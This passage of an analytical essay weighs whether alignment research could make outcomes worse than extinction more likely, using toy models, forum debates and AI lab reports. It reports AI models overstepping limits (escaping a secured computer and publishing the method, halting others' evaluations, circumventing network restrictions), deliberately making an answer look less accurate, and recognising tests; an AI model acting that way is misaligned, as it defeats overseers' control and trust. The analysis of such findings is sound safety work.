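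Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). In five of the seven training runs that produced the effect, stopping earlier would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. Models that started out better aligned tended to deteriorate more. This fits the idea that a reversal is worse when a model is closer to human values, but Schreiber and Goldstein caution that these models may simply be more sensitive to any further training.

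The strongest reversal so far comes from reward models, the programs that score answers when developers train a language model. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) trained two of them on 1,000 pairs of answers about either medicine or finance, with the harmful answer marked as the better one. Before this training, one of the reward models never preferred harmful advice in a test covering eight fields. Afterwards, it preferred harmful advice in 86% to 97% of cases in the fields it hadn't been trained on. When they instead trained it to prefer polite medical answers, it chose harmful advice in only about 10% of cases.

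On broad questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, the reversal was much weaker. The reward model preferred the harmful answer in 17% of cases after the medical training and 37% after the financial training. A complete reversal would have brought both figures close to 100%. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes the effect in language models as broad but uneven across questions.

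The misaligned models also differ from each other. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) trained eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and hostility to humanity. Models with almost the same overall rate of misalignment could behave badly in very different ways. Researchers still disagree about the cause. Some think the training strengthens a villainous persona already in the model, while others point to the intentions that the data imply or to the training process itself.

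These experiments make reversals of values less hypothetical, but they provide little evidence about k. The models gave bad answers to questions, and nobody measured what they would do with lasting power over the world. In most of the experiments, researchers chose harmful training data on purpose, whereas the GPT-2 error was an accident.

### How common the worst cases would have to be

The value of k depends on how bad the worst near misses are and on what share of near misses they make up. In the two-dimensional dart model, research raises expected disvalue at some stage if k is above 1.125. Suppose that most near misses have a disvalue of 0.5, and that a share q of them have a much higher disvalue D. The threshold is then

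q = (1.125 − 0.5)/(D − 0.5)

The table applies this to a reversal like SignFlip under four sets of assumptions. All the figures are illustrations.

| How the reversal compares | D | Share of near misses needed |
|---|---|---|
| Classical utilitarian; it contains as much suffering as a good outcome contains happiness | 2 | 42% |
| The same, but suffering counts ten times as much | 11 | 6% |
| Classical utilitarian; it contains 100 times as much suffering as a good outcome contains happiness | 101 | 0.6% |
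| Only suffering counts; a wide miss contains a millionth as much, and a good outcome none | 1,000,000 | 1 in 1.6 million |

The third row may be more realistic than the first, even for a classical utilitarian. A reversed AI would use everything it controlled to produce suffering, whereas people in a good future would probably use only part of their resources to produce happiness.

In the first row, reversals would have to be almost as common as all other near misses combined, and neither the proofs nor the experiments give any reason to expect that. In the last row, even a very rare reversal would be enough, and no existing experiment can rule out a probability that small. Someone who accepts the first row's assumptions could largely settle the question by learning that a typical near miss is mild, but someone who accepts the last row's would learn almost nothing about k from that.

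## How likely a near miss would be

A high k matters little unless near misses are reasonably likely. In the dart model, their probability depends partly on the width of the ring between a good outcome and extinction, which is an assumption of the model. Nobody has measured the real width, and arguments about it mostly depend on whether an AI with flawed values would leave anyone alive.

### Survival as evidence of success

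Beth Barnes's *Considerations on interaction between AI and expected value of the future* lists arguments for and against expecting a future in which humanity survives to be good by default. Most people would like the world to be good for everyone in it, and technology makes that easier to achieve. But competition may reward the most ruthless, and AI could let a single sociopath override the milder wishes of the majority. One commenter is more pessimistic and expects that, if humanity survives, a single AI will be in control, with values that narrowly miss the intended ones and cause a great deal of suffering.

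A sceptic replied that failed alignment usually leaves no people, and described two typical failures. In the first, the AI may pursue a flawed proxy, such as keeping its reward signal on instead of carrying out the request that earns the reward. A "person" is complicated to specify, so an AI that optimises such a proxy is unlikely to preserve people by luck. In the second, a "daemon", a process inside the AI with its own goal, may take over. Its goal would probably be completely alien, and the universe would again end up without people.

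The sceptic allowed for one exception. If our world is a simulation, a daemon might have the values of whoever runs the simulation. If they evolved as we did, those values might involve human concepts. The sceptic thought this unlikely, and added that the resulting universe might just as easily be good.

The gloomier reader objected that these failures all end in extinction, so they don't show what happens if people survive. The sceptic answered with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence. If an aligned AI always keeps people alive and a misaligned one rarely does, survival makes alignment likely, unless it was very unlikely to begin with.

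Let a be the probability of alignment and s the probability that people survive a misaligned AI. Among futures with survivors, the misaligned share is

(1 − a)s / (a + (1 − a)s)

The sceptic gave no figures, so suppose for illustration that s, the chance that a misaligned future has survivors, is 5%. If alignment has a 30% chance, then out of 100 possible futures, 30 are aligned and 3.5 are misaligned with survivors. The misaligned share of futures with survivors is therefore 3.5/33.5, or about 10%. If alignment has only a 1% chance, that share is 4.95/5.95, or about 83%. With s at 5%, most futures with survivors are misaligned whenever the chance of alignment is below about 4.8%.

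The gloomier reader did think alignment was that unlikely, calling it a tiny target. In this reader's view, many kinds of partial alignment surround that target, in which people stay alive but lose something important, and losing even one or two such things could make life bad. The sceptic, on this view, was assuming without argument that an AI good enough to keep people alive would probably get almost everything else right too. The two ended up disagreeing about the chance of full alignment and about how much room there is for partial alignment that doesn't kill everyone, and neither had evidence for a particular value of either quantity.

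### From the share of survivors to near-miss risk

Expected disvalue depends on the overall probability of a near miss, not on the share of surviving futures that are misaligned, which the two readers argued about. If every misaligned future with survivors is a near miss, that probability is (1 − a)s, where a is the chance of alignment and s is the chance of surviving a misaligned AI. With s at 5%, raising the chance of alignment from 1% to 30% lowers the probability of a near miss from 5% to 3.5%. The misaligned share falls from 83% to 10% over the same range, almost entirely because good futures become more likely. The probability of a near miss can never exceed s, so the chance of surviving a misaligned AI matters a great deal.

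That chance may be much higher than 5%. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* rejects the claim that a takeover by misaligned AIs would almost certainly kill everyone. AIs with no reason to keep people alive, either from their own values or from outside incentives, would kill everyone, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion. But AIs misaligned enough to take over might still care a little about keeping people alive. The author guesses that, given a takeover, human extinction is about 25% likely and the expected death toll is about half of all living people. These figures imply that a takeover that stopped short of extinction would kill about a third of people on average.

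The table compares a 5% chance of survival with the 75% chance that this guess implies. The last two columns apply the two-dimensional dart model to each pair of figures. They show the radius of the outer circle if the inner one has a radius of 1, and the value of k above which research would raise expected disvalue at some stage.

| Chance of alignment | Survival if misaligned | Misaligned share of surviving futures | Near-miss risk | Outer radius | Threshold for k |
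|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5% | 10% | 3.5% | 1.07 | 8.0 |
| 1% | 5% | 83% | 5% | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| 30% | 75% | 64% | 53% | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| 1% | 75% | 99% | 74% | 11.8 | 1.01 |

The top row shows the sceptic's view that the near-miss ring is a thin rim around the bullseye. On that view, research could do harm at any stage only if near misses were, on average, at least eight times as bad as extinction. In the second row, the threshold is 1.2 times as bad, although the chance of surviving a misaligned AI is the same.

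The table probably overstates near-miss risk in its last two rows, because survival under a misaligned AI doesn't have to be miserable. An AI that cared slightly about people might leave them a small part of its resources and otherwise ignore them. Such a future could be much worse than what was possible and still be far better than extinction. The more common these futures are, the lower k is.

The calculation also treats s as fixed, but research could change it. Suppose a research programme raised the chance of alignment from 1% to 10%, and raised s, the chance of surviving a misaligned AI, from 5% to 20% because even misaligned AIs now had some concern for people. Near-miss risk would rise from 5% to 18%, while extinction risk would fall from 94% to 72%. The programme would do harm if k were above about 1.7. If it had left s at 5%, near-miss risk would have fallen slightly, and the programme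 would have done good no matter how bad near misses were.

### Suffering without survivors

A near miss can happen without human survival. In MisconfiguredMinds, the AI builds the minds that suffer, possibly after everyone now alive has died. The sceptic's point about proxies still applies, since an AI must have some idea of human-like minds before it can fill galaxies with them. The Bayes calculation leaves out near misses in which humans don't survive, so (1 − a)s can understate near-miss risk.

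Another commenter on Barnes's post argued that most dystopias would soon lead to extinction, because humans would be a liability in a ruthless struggle for resources. Such dystopias would last only if the AIs had some constraint against killing people, which would be a kind of alignment, perhaps a broken one. Someone replied that the AIs competing with each other might also be able to suffer.

The commenter thought this unlikely unless somebody aimed for it or trained AIs in conditions much closer to evolution than expected. The reply was that a struggle for scarce resources is an evolution-like process, and that many of the computations involved would probably resemble agents. The commenter answered that evolution would come too late to matter, because a system that is already intelligent, can modify itself and understands why it should stay in existence may have nothing to gain from pleasure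 and pain. If the commenter is wrong, some of the suffering would occur in extinction outcomes rather than near misses. This would lower k for the same reason as the by-product suffering on Gloor's list.

### Encoding preferences bit by bit

The forum post *Accurate Models of AI Risk Are Hyperexistential Exfohazards* gives a reason to think nobody would build a hell by accident. (An exfohazard is information that does harm if too many people know it.) The post describes alignment as encoding human preferences into an AGI bit by bit. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so each bit halves the range of goals the AI might have. Better tools can encode more bits. According to the post, current training essentially picks an AI's preferences at random, while perfect tools for reading and editing its internal workings could encode any number of bits.

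Describing a perfect world would take many thousands of bits, and describing hell would take about as many because it is the same description with the sign reversed. Developers with tools good enough to build a hell could therefore almost certainly build a utopia. With weaker tools, they would get an AI with random preferences, which would kill everyone quickly and painlessly. The post concludes that an accidental suffering maximiser is possible only in "a very, very narrow range of technical capabilities".

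Suppose that descriptions of utopia and hell each take 1,000 bits and differ only in the bit for the sign. If developers can set 990 of the other bits correctly and chance decides the remaining ten, including the sign, the probability of hell is about one in a thousand. If they can set only 980, it is about one in a million. Hell is a serious possibility only when almost all the other bits are right, and utopia is then equally likely because chance decides the sign.

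Some commenters on the forum post *Why are we so complacent about AI hell?* make similar arguments. One says that randomly chosen goals would very rarely produce astronomically bad or astronomically good outcomes, but that powerful intelligences are already aiming for the good ones. Another accepts that a system trained to produce flourishing might produce its opposite, but sees no reason to expect this more often than not.

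A third commenter thinks accidental suffering is unlikely but, like Arbital's entry, describes the best and worst goals as very close together in design. The commenter worries that step-by-step progress towards one could make the other more likely. Both views can be true, because a sign error may be improbable at every stage and still become more probable as the description of the goal becomes more complete.

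### Errors made while aiming at a good world

The bits argument is about an AI that maximises suffering, which requires a nearly complete description of hell. Most near misses instead require a description of a good world that is nearly complete but contains a mistake.

Suppose the developers try to set all 1,000 bits for a good world, and each bit independently has a one in a thousand chance of coming out wrong. They get every bit right 37% of the time, exactly one wrong 37% of the time, and two or more wrong 26% of the time. The sign is wrong only once in a thousand attempts, so a SignFlip is as unlikely as the post says. But 63% of attempts produce an AI whose goal differs from the intended one.

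The chance that one of these attempts leads to something worse than extinction depends on how many bits are critical, meaning that an error in any one of them would cause such an outcome. The chance is about 1% if ten bits are critical, about 10% if a hundred are, and 63% if all of them are. The more pessimistic commenter on Barnes's post seems to believe that a large share are critical, at least in the sense that an error would make life bad. The bits model doesn't include this share, so it can't show whether the commenter is right.

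It also leaves open whether the dangerous range of capabilities is narrow. Suppose an AI with one to ten wrong bits is a near miss and an AI with more than ten causes extinction. Near misses are then more likely than not when the error rate per bit is between about 0.07% and 1.07%. This range is only one percentage point wide, but if each advance in research halved the error rate, the field would need about four advances to cross it, which may take years.

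The claim that current training picks preferences at random is also disputed. A commenter on the post expects the first AGI to come from training on data people have produced or selected. Such a system might be partly aligned from the start, and safeguards might compensate for the remaining misalignment. The author replied that even the original proposal for "alignment by default" gave it a chance of about 10% at best. If the commenter is right, ordinary training supplies many of the bits without anyone having to encode them, which makes extinction less likely and any remaining errors more likely to be near misses.

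A small error may also matter less if someone can correct it later. Another commenter on Barnes's post, steven0461, argued that most bad human values come from mistakes about the world or about moral philosophy, and that people can be expected to correct them on reflection. An AI that copied today's values but left people free to reflect might then recover from a bad start, so a wider range of starting values could lead to a good outcome. Another comment warned that people might ask their AIs to lock in their beliefs to gain status within their group. In the past, many people made a show of going to church constantly and avoiding sceptics for much the same reason.

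### Estimates of the probabilities

*Why are we so complacent about AI hell?* is one of the few attempts to put numbers on outcomes worse than extinction. Its guess is a 0.1% to 10% chance of an s-risk between now and shortly after superintelligence arrives, with extinction "somewhat more likely". It starts from a 90% chance that several powerful AIs emerge at about the same time, then puts s-risks at 1% to 10% as likely as that, because a single coordination failure between the AIs could start a war.

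These steps give a range of 0.9% to 9%, so the author's stated range extends well below what the reasoning supports.

The one-in-ten estimate is for s-risks in general, mostly those that come from conflict. In the comments, the author called it a "wild guess", and a reader thought it was too high. The reader pointed out that a paperclip maximiser cares only about paperclips, so nobody can blackmail it by threatening to torture simulated people, and asked whether the author was assuming that the AIs would be almost aligned. The author said yes, and added that GPT-4 already sounded fairly aligned, "maybe dangerously so". The estimate therefore includes near misses where others can threaten an almost aligned AI, as well as those where the AI's own mistakes cause suffering.

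*Accurate Models of AI Risk Are Hyperexistential Exfohazards* gives a much higher figure for a different danger, a permanent dystopia caused by human rulers and institutions rather than by an error in an AI's values. It puts the risk above 90% if people could align AI only with narrow tasks and used it to halt further AI research. One critic asked who would prefer such a future, since most people want good things for humanity in the abstract.

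Surveys of AI researchers cover far more people, but pE and pN can't be worked out from the answers because the questions don't distinguish extinction from anything worse. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 researchers about the long-run effects of AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents divided 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", and the median answer for "extremely bad" was 5%. The survey gave human extinction as its example of an extremely bad outcome, so a researcher who feared suffering on a vast scale would have used the same category as one who expected everybody to die painlessly. A separate question combined extinction with similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, which could include both miserable and comfortable futures.

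## Where research now stands on the curve

The same amount of alignment research can do harm at one stage and good at another. In the dart model, if a near miss is three times as bad as extinction, cutting the spread of errors from 3 to 2 raises expected disvalue from 1.62 to 2.00, but cutting it from 1.5 to 1 lowers expected disvalue from 2.13 to 1.80. So people who agree about everything else in the model can still disagree about whether more research is a good idea, because they disagree about how far it has already come.

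### What developers would achieve anyway

If Steven Byrnes is right, humanity is well along the curve before any specialised research begins, because the obvious methods any developer would try are enough to avoid random goals. Further research would move an AI's goals from vaguely right towards right, which he expects to reduce both extinction risk and s-risk.

Byrnes put his three kinds of AI on a number line to find out where he and MichaelStJules disagreed, with the intended goals at 1, vaguely related goals at 2 and random goals at 3. He claimed that there is very little probability between 2 and 3, and that moving from 2 towards 1 probably reduces s-risk. MichaelStJules wasn't convinced by either claim, though he wasn't confident that either was wrong.

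Even if random goals are very unlikely, extinction may not be. An AI with vaguely related goals could still kill everyone. Growiec and Prettner's paper describes one that supplies most of what people consume but leaves out oxygen. The number line measures how close the goals are, not what happens to people, so the boundary between extinction and near misses could lie anywhere between 1 and 2. If it lies close to 1, research could still turn many possible extinctions into near misses when random goals are already unlikely.

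MichaelStJules worried that an AI more interested in sentient beings might create far more of them, making near misses more severe. He thought this could apply at every point on the curve. Suppose, for illustration, that research cuts the chance of a near miss from 60% to 50% and turns the difference into good outcomes. If the remaining near misses contain more minds and their average disvalue rises by more than a fifth, the expected disvalue from near misses increases.

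Byrnes agreed that an AI aligned with the full range of human values brings risks that other AIs don't, namely sign errors and threats from rival AIs. But he doubted that many people were trying to build one, because some leading researchers had said that aligning AI with limited tasks was a better aim. He later added a note calling this an overstatement.

His doubt is less reassuring now, because Anthropic trains its Claude models to follow a "constitution", a document that describes the values and character it wants them to have. The constitution is much closer to a broad description of good values than to a single limited task.

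### When the direction is unknown

MichaelStJules said he had "complex cluelessness" about research into teaching values to AI. Philosophers use this term when there are serious considerations on both sides and no good way to weigh them. He feared that, if the possible harm was large enough, the same uncertainty could extend to AI safety as a whole.

Byrnes found this too pessimistic. He imagined two equally skilled teams about to play a complicated new board game. One spends an hour studying the rules and planning, while the other throws the rulebook away and watches television. Byrnes would bet on the first team, even though it has no feedback and some of its ideas may backfire. He thought it was likewise better in expectation for a researcher to consider what would happen if a cosmic ray flipped a bit in an AI than for nobody to consider it.

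The comparison works well for research of that kind, which looks for a particular error to prevent it, but less well for alignment research in general. In a board game, the worst a team can do is lose, and a team that ignores the rules will probably lose anyway. According to the near-miss argument, a failed attempt at alignment can turn out worse than no attempt, and the game has no equivalent.

MichaelStJules said that learning about sign errors had been useful and had changed what he did, but had also left him more clueless about almost every intervention. He had begun to look for combinations of projects that would hedge against each other. He accepted that unpublished research is mostly harmless apart from the time it takes. Publication is harder to judge, since other people may use the results to pursue different values.

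Byrnes then suggested that they were talking past each other. He said some safety research is good on some plausible views and harmless on all of them, so researchers can publish it. Other research is good on some plausible views and bad on others, so it should be examined case by case, and perhaps changed before publication to remove its risks. He put most current technical work in the harmless group and thought MichaelStJules put almost all of it in the disputed one. MichaelStJules agreed that this was the crux. He added that possibilities like a flipped bit put a lot of work in the disputed group, although he wasn't worried about cosmic rays themselves, which seemed unlikely and easy to guard against.

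They also differed over how much a speculative harm should count. Byrnes pointed out that a firefighter aiming a hose at a burning wall doesn't stop to wonder what else might happen if the wall gets wet. He would drop a project with a clear and specific benefit only if it had a comparably clear and specific risk. MichaelStJules replied that the benefits and risks of AI safety work looked much more symmetrical to him than those in the firefighter example. He asked whether a reasonable person could disagree that a trade-off was worth making, and he assumed the answer was yes until somebody had worked through the details.

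He also objected to using a single set of probabilities, and wanted to see whether the answer held under every reasonable set. In the dart model, it might not. With a near miss at 3, the two cuts in the spread of errors described at the start of this section change expected disvalue by +0.37 and −0.33, so someone who finds both cases reasonable can't say whether it rises or falls. If the research also has a guaranteed benefit of 0.01, the range becomes +0.36 to −0.34. The direction is still unclear, even though a small known benefit would settle a close decision under ordinary uncertainty.

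This is a coherent way to treat uncertainty, but it makes it very hard to recommend anything, including a halt to the research. MichaelStJules himself suggested that a formal treatment might partly solve this by giving less weight to long chains of cause and effect, which are fragile and likely to have unforeseen effects in the opposite direction. Byrnes said his argument wasn't watertight and claimed only that alignment research probably lowers s-risk on balance.

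### More research or less

In 2023 Lukas Gloor agreed that progress in alignment could shift failures from AIs far from human values to near misses. But he argued that AI companies would still try to align their systems even if all the researchers whom effective altruism had inspired to work on alignment stopped. These researchers can therefore choose only between more alignment research and less.

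This can reverse the answer. Suppose companies alone would cut the spread of errors to 1.5, and outside researchers help bring it down to 1. With a near miss at 3, expected disvalue is 1 if nobody does alignment research, 2.13 with the companies' work alone, and 1.80 with both. The outside researchers have then improved the future, even though alignment research as a whole has made it worse. If the companies alone would cut the spread only to 3, and the outside researchers help bring it down to 2, the outside researchers do harm.

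Gloor concluded that it is hard to tell whether additional alignment work raises or lowers s-risk, and argued that this uncertainty makes the work's expected effect on s-risk small. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the outsiders lower expected disvalue by 0.33 and a 40% chance that they raise it by 0.37. On average they lower it by about 0.05, roughly a seventh of the effect in either case. Gloor therefore thought it more useful to add measures aimed directly at s-risk, so that the combined work would lower it.

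His argument replaces the question of how much research there has been with how well companies would do on their own, so it doesn't show where the field is on the curve. Nobody can directly observe how companies would do on their own either, because they already use outside research and employ people who came from the outside research community.

### Average and rare misbehaviour

Tests of current AI models offer some evidence about how well alignment works. Developers publish many of the results in system cards, reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which the company offered only to selected partners in April 2026, reports that the model was the best-aligned Anthropic had released on almost every measure, but that it probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk. Anthropic compares it to an experienced mountain guide who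 is more careful than a novice but leads clients on more dangerous climbs.

To study how the model usually behaves, Anthropic put it in invented situations, often with another AI playing the user, and produced tens or hundreds of thousands of transcripts. Experts read hundreds or thousands of them. Deceptive behaviour was less than half as common as in the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, and testers who tried to get the model to help with misuse succeeded less than half as often. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, it cheated less than any previous Claude model. But when outside testers started it off with text in which it was already sabotaging its safeguards, it was more than twice as likely as earlier models to continue the sabotage.

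For rare behaviour, Anthropic relied on automated reviews of the model's training and its use inside the company. The table gives some of the rates, though those for internal use mostly reflect earlier versions of the model.

| Behaviour | Setting | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gaining more access than intended after meeting an obstacle | Training | about 0.2% of episodes |
| Trying to get around network restrictions | Training | about 0.05% of episodes |
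| Succeeding in getting around them | Training | about 0.01% of episodes |
| Trying to get around restrictions to reach a user's goal | Internal use | under 0.01% of completions |
| Clear dishonesty | Internal use | under 0.0002% of completions |

Some of the cases were serious. In one test, a simulated user asked an early version of the model to escape from a secured computer and send the researcher a message. It escaped and emailed the researcher, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. In another case, a researcher asked an early version to stop one evaluation, and it shut down everyone else's similar evaluations, despite warnings to be careful. In a third case, another version came across the exact answer to a question by a forbidden method and reasoned that its own answer shouldn't look too accurate.

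Anthropic saw a few dozen significant incidents inside the company, nearly all with early versions of the model. It had tested the first version for 24 hours before allowing wider internal use, and found no sign of coherent misaligned goals. Those tests missed the most worrying behaviour, which was discovered only when staff used the model for real work. Very long sessions were hard to imitate in automated tests, and the worst acts were too rare to show up in a small sample. If a model does something once in 500,000 attempts, for example, 5,000 ordinary tests have only about a 1% chance of catching it. Testers can design situations that provoke the behaviour, but then the rate they measure depends on the design.

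Scores on these tests haven't improved with every new model. Anthropic rated Claude Mythos 5 slightly behind Mythos Preview and found that it still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to serve a user's goals. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had the best scores of any model so far on Anthropic's main alignment test, which covers thousands of simulated scenarios. It was much less likely than recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse or to overstep its limits. Anthropic had added longer tasks, impossible tasks and situations based on real incidents to its testing, but said the testing still had limits.

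A model that is safe in one area may not be safe in another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that in agentic tests, where the model can take actions by itself, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model tested. These tests were run without the extra safeguards used in the released product. In long conversations, the model had become safer on biological weapons but less safe on surveillance and influence operations.

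Real break-ins were behind some of the new tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained access to other organisations' computers during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet. Anthropic found three cases after searching about 141,000 transcripts, and the fourth in a set that this search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan picked out, and found no other case as severe.

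The apparent risk depends on which transcripts one counts. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is about one in 120 million. The smaller group is security tests in which the model might have had internet access, while the larger one includes many tasks that gave it no opportunity to break into anything. Neither rate measures how often a model would do something similar in a new situation.

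Anthropic raised its overall rating of the risk over the same months. It had called the risk from Mythos Preview "very low", though higher than for earlier models. By September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low", because the incidents had made the company less certain. It kept that rating for Opus 5.5, despite that model's record scores. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed that "low" was still right for the later Mythos 5.2, but complained that such ratings ultimately rest on "vibes".

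Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives the reasoning behind the change. It separates severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour, which Anthropic considers very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. The limitations it lists include the possibility that context-specific misalignment is harder to find and more harmful than expected, and that a model's tendencies may change suddenly with scale.

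METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of Anthropic's Risk Report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers call their review relatively lightweight. They worked only from the report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though they say they changed none of their conclusions. According to a heading in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk is low.

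### From conduct to the curve

These findings give Byrnes's view some support. Anthropic is fairly confident that the severe acts of early Mythos Preview versions were attempts to finish a user's task by unwanted means, rather than the pursuit of some unrelated hidden goal. In Byrnes's terms, the failures were vaguely related to what people wanted, not random. In the dart model, near-miss risk peaks when near misses make up eight-ninths of all failures. If almost all of a future AI's failures were near misses, research would already be past the peak.

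Getting from one to the other takes several doubtful steps. A failure related to the user's task needn't be a near miss, because a powerful AI that removed every obstacle to its task might remove people too. Byrnes was describing what would happen without a safety community, whereas Anthropic puts a lot of alignment research into its models. The experiments on emergent misalignment also showed that small amounts of further training can change a model's behavior.

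A model with a hidden goal might also behave well whenever it suspected a test. Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's internal activity and found signs that the model considered, without saying so, that it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests. Anthropic thinks this rate is low enough for the tests, together with its other evidence, to give a reasonable picture of the model. But Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that the company also accepts that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, which would weaken the evidence from behaviour.

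The guide comparison explains why the best-aligned model was also the most dangerous, but the cause it gives differs from the one in the near-miss argument. In the near-miss argument, better alignment itself makes some failures worse. Anthropic attributes the added risk to greater ability and the new uses that come with it, and found that the model's tendencies had improved. If severe acts become half as common but each does three times as much damage, expected harm rises by half, even if alignment has only helped. The rise in danger therefore doesn't show that alignment research is still on the harmful side of the peak.

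Critics doubt that the scores measure alignment at all. *Claude Mythos*, by Thezvi, quotes Nate Soares of MIRI, who argues that Anthropic superficially trained away visible signs of strategic thinking about unwanted actions, and that those signs were warnings. If he is right, the scores could keep improving while the model's underlying values got no closer to the target. Anthropic would presumably answer that, apart from its review of training, none of its assessments used the same tools, prompts or detailed scenarios as training, and many covered behaviour that training didn't directly target. That makes it less likely that the model had only learned to pass the tests, but it is still evidence about behaviour rather than values.

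The systems tested also have limited power. They can leak a file or break into a computer, but they can't decide what the future contains. The tests don't measure what a much more capable AI would value, or how much suffering it would cause if it controlled a galaxy's resources. The AI in MisconfiguredMinds could pass them all, because its mistaken idea of a happy mind would make no difference until it could build minds.

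## Models in which delay or success adds risk

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, argue that some safety work makes AI more dangerous. If an AI will eventually fail, and failure does more damage the more powerful the AI has become, then work that postpones the failure makes it worse. The argument doesn't depend on how close the AI's values are to human ones, so it would apply even if near misses were impossible.

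### The doomed climber

In their example, a climber four feet off the ground asks an onlooker for chalk, which would help her climb higher. The onlooker is certain that she will fall eventually. A fall from four feet would break a few bones, but a fall from higher up could kill her, so the onlooker should refuse.

The version for AI has four premises:

- **Certain failure:** a safety failure will happen.
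- **Getting worse:** the more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
- **Comparison:** the expected power of AI at its first failure is higher with safety work than without it.
- **Common decency:** we shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things go worse.

Cappelen and colleagues define a failure as an event that directly causes at least 10,000 deaths. Their argument doesn't cover every safety measure. For example, sterilising a scalpel doesn't make it more dangerous later, and locking a door doesn't make burglars stronger.

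The argument doesn't cover a pause in AI development either. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper by Cappelen and colleagues, one reader objected that a pause is the main safety measure people are asking for and that the climber analogy fits it poorly. A pause would limit AI's power, so the comparison premise would be false. The paper lists bans on some AI research and restrictions on hardware among its possible policy implications.

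For example, suppose an AI's power grows by one unit a year and the harm from a failure equals the AI's power at the time, so a failure in year 10 does 10 units of harm. Without safety work, the AI has a 50% chance of failing each year, so the first failure comes in year 2 on average. If safety work cuts the annual chance to 10%, the first failure comes in year 10 on average, and expected harm rises from 2 units to 10. At an annual chance of 1%, expected harm is 100 units.

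If failure is certain, the argument therefore predicts a steady rise. In the three-outcome model, certain failure means that the probability of a good outcome is zero. Safety work can then affect only how bad the failure is, which an extra term represented in the earlier accounting formula.

### When the argument stops working

Let f be the chance that the AI ever fails, and H the average harm if it does. Expected harm is f × H. If safety work changes these from f₀ and H₀ to f₁ and H₁, it does good when

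f₁/f₀ < H₀/H₁

Safety work does good only if it cuts the chance of ever failing by a larger factor than the delay raises the harm of a failure. If failure was otherwise certain and the delay makes it five times as bad, as in the example, the work has to bring that chance below 20%.

An AI with some chance of failing every year will eventually fail unless the danger ends or the annual chance shrinks fast enough. Suppose the danger has a 5% chance of ending for good after each year without a failure. If p is the annual chance of failure, the chance that either the AI fails or the danger ends in a given year is s = p + 0.05(1 − p). The chance of ever failing is then p/s, the average harm of a failure is 1/s, and expected harm is p/s². The last column of the table shows the original case, in which the danger never ends.

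| Annual chance of failure | Chance of ever failing | Average harm of a failure | Expected harm | Expected harm if the danger never ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 1.9 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 20% | 83% | 4.2 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 10% | 69% | 6.9 | 4.8 | 10 |
| 5% | 51% | 10.3 | 5.3 | 20 |
| 1% | 17% | 16.8 | 2.8 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 19.6 | 0.4 | 1,000 |

A 5% chance of escape is enough to make expected harm rise and then fall, instead of rising steadily. Expected harm is highest when the chance of ever failing is a little over a half. It returns to its starting level of 1.8 only when the annual chance of failure has fallen to about 0.55% and the chance of ever failing to about 10%. So even if failure is avoidable, a moderate amount of safety work can increase expected harm.

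Two of the three philosophers later co-wrote *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025), which describes four ways the danger might end: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, humanity bans the research, powerful AIs have no goal that leads them to destroy us, or people can reliably detect and disable the ones that do. They think all four face serious obstacles, but in a reply to critics they say that none of their own objections proves that alignment will fail. This makes the claim that failure is certain a weak basis for conclusions about extinction or anything worse. It doesn't contradict the three philosophers' earlier paper, because humanity could survive for thousands of years and still suffer a disaster that killed 10,000 people.

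The result also depends on how fast the harm grows. If it doubled every year without limit, expected harm in this model would be infinite at any annual chance of failure between zero and about 47%. If harm has a ceiling M, expected harm can't exceed f × M, so safety work has certainly reduced expected harm once f is below the original expected harm divided by M.

The worst that can happen to the climber is death. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that the harm from AI has any such limit, because an AI that could kill everybody could also enslave and torture people forever. So once AI is powerful enough to cause extinction, the argument depends on there being outcomes worse than extinction, as the near-miss argument does.

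In their later reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues give a reason to doubt that such outcomes are likely. They ask whether competition for resources that led AIs to push people down to subsistence would also lead them to push people below it, and so to extinction. If so, the worst harm AI could do to people is about as bad as extinction, and further delay adds little harm once AI can do that much. This argument doesn't cover artificial minds, which an AI might have reasons to create and keep running.

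### Optimism, mitigation and holism

Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply. One comes from optimists, who deny that failure is certain. They have to show that safety can improve faster than the danger grows. Showing that safety work makes disasters rarer isn't enough, because rarer disasters come later and are therefore worse.

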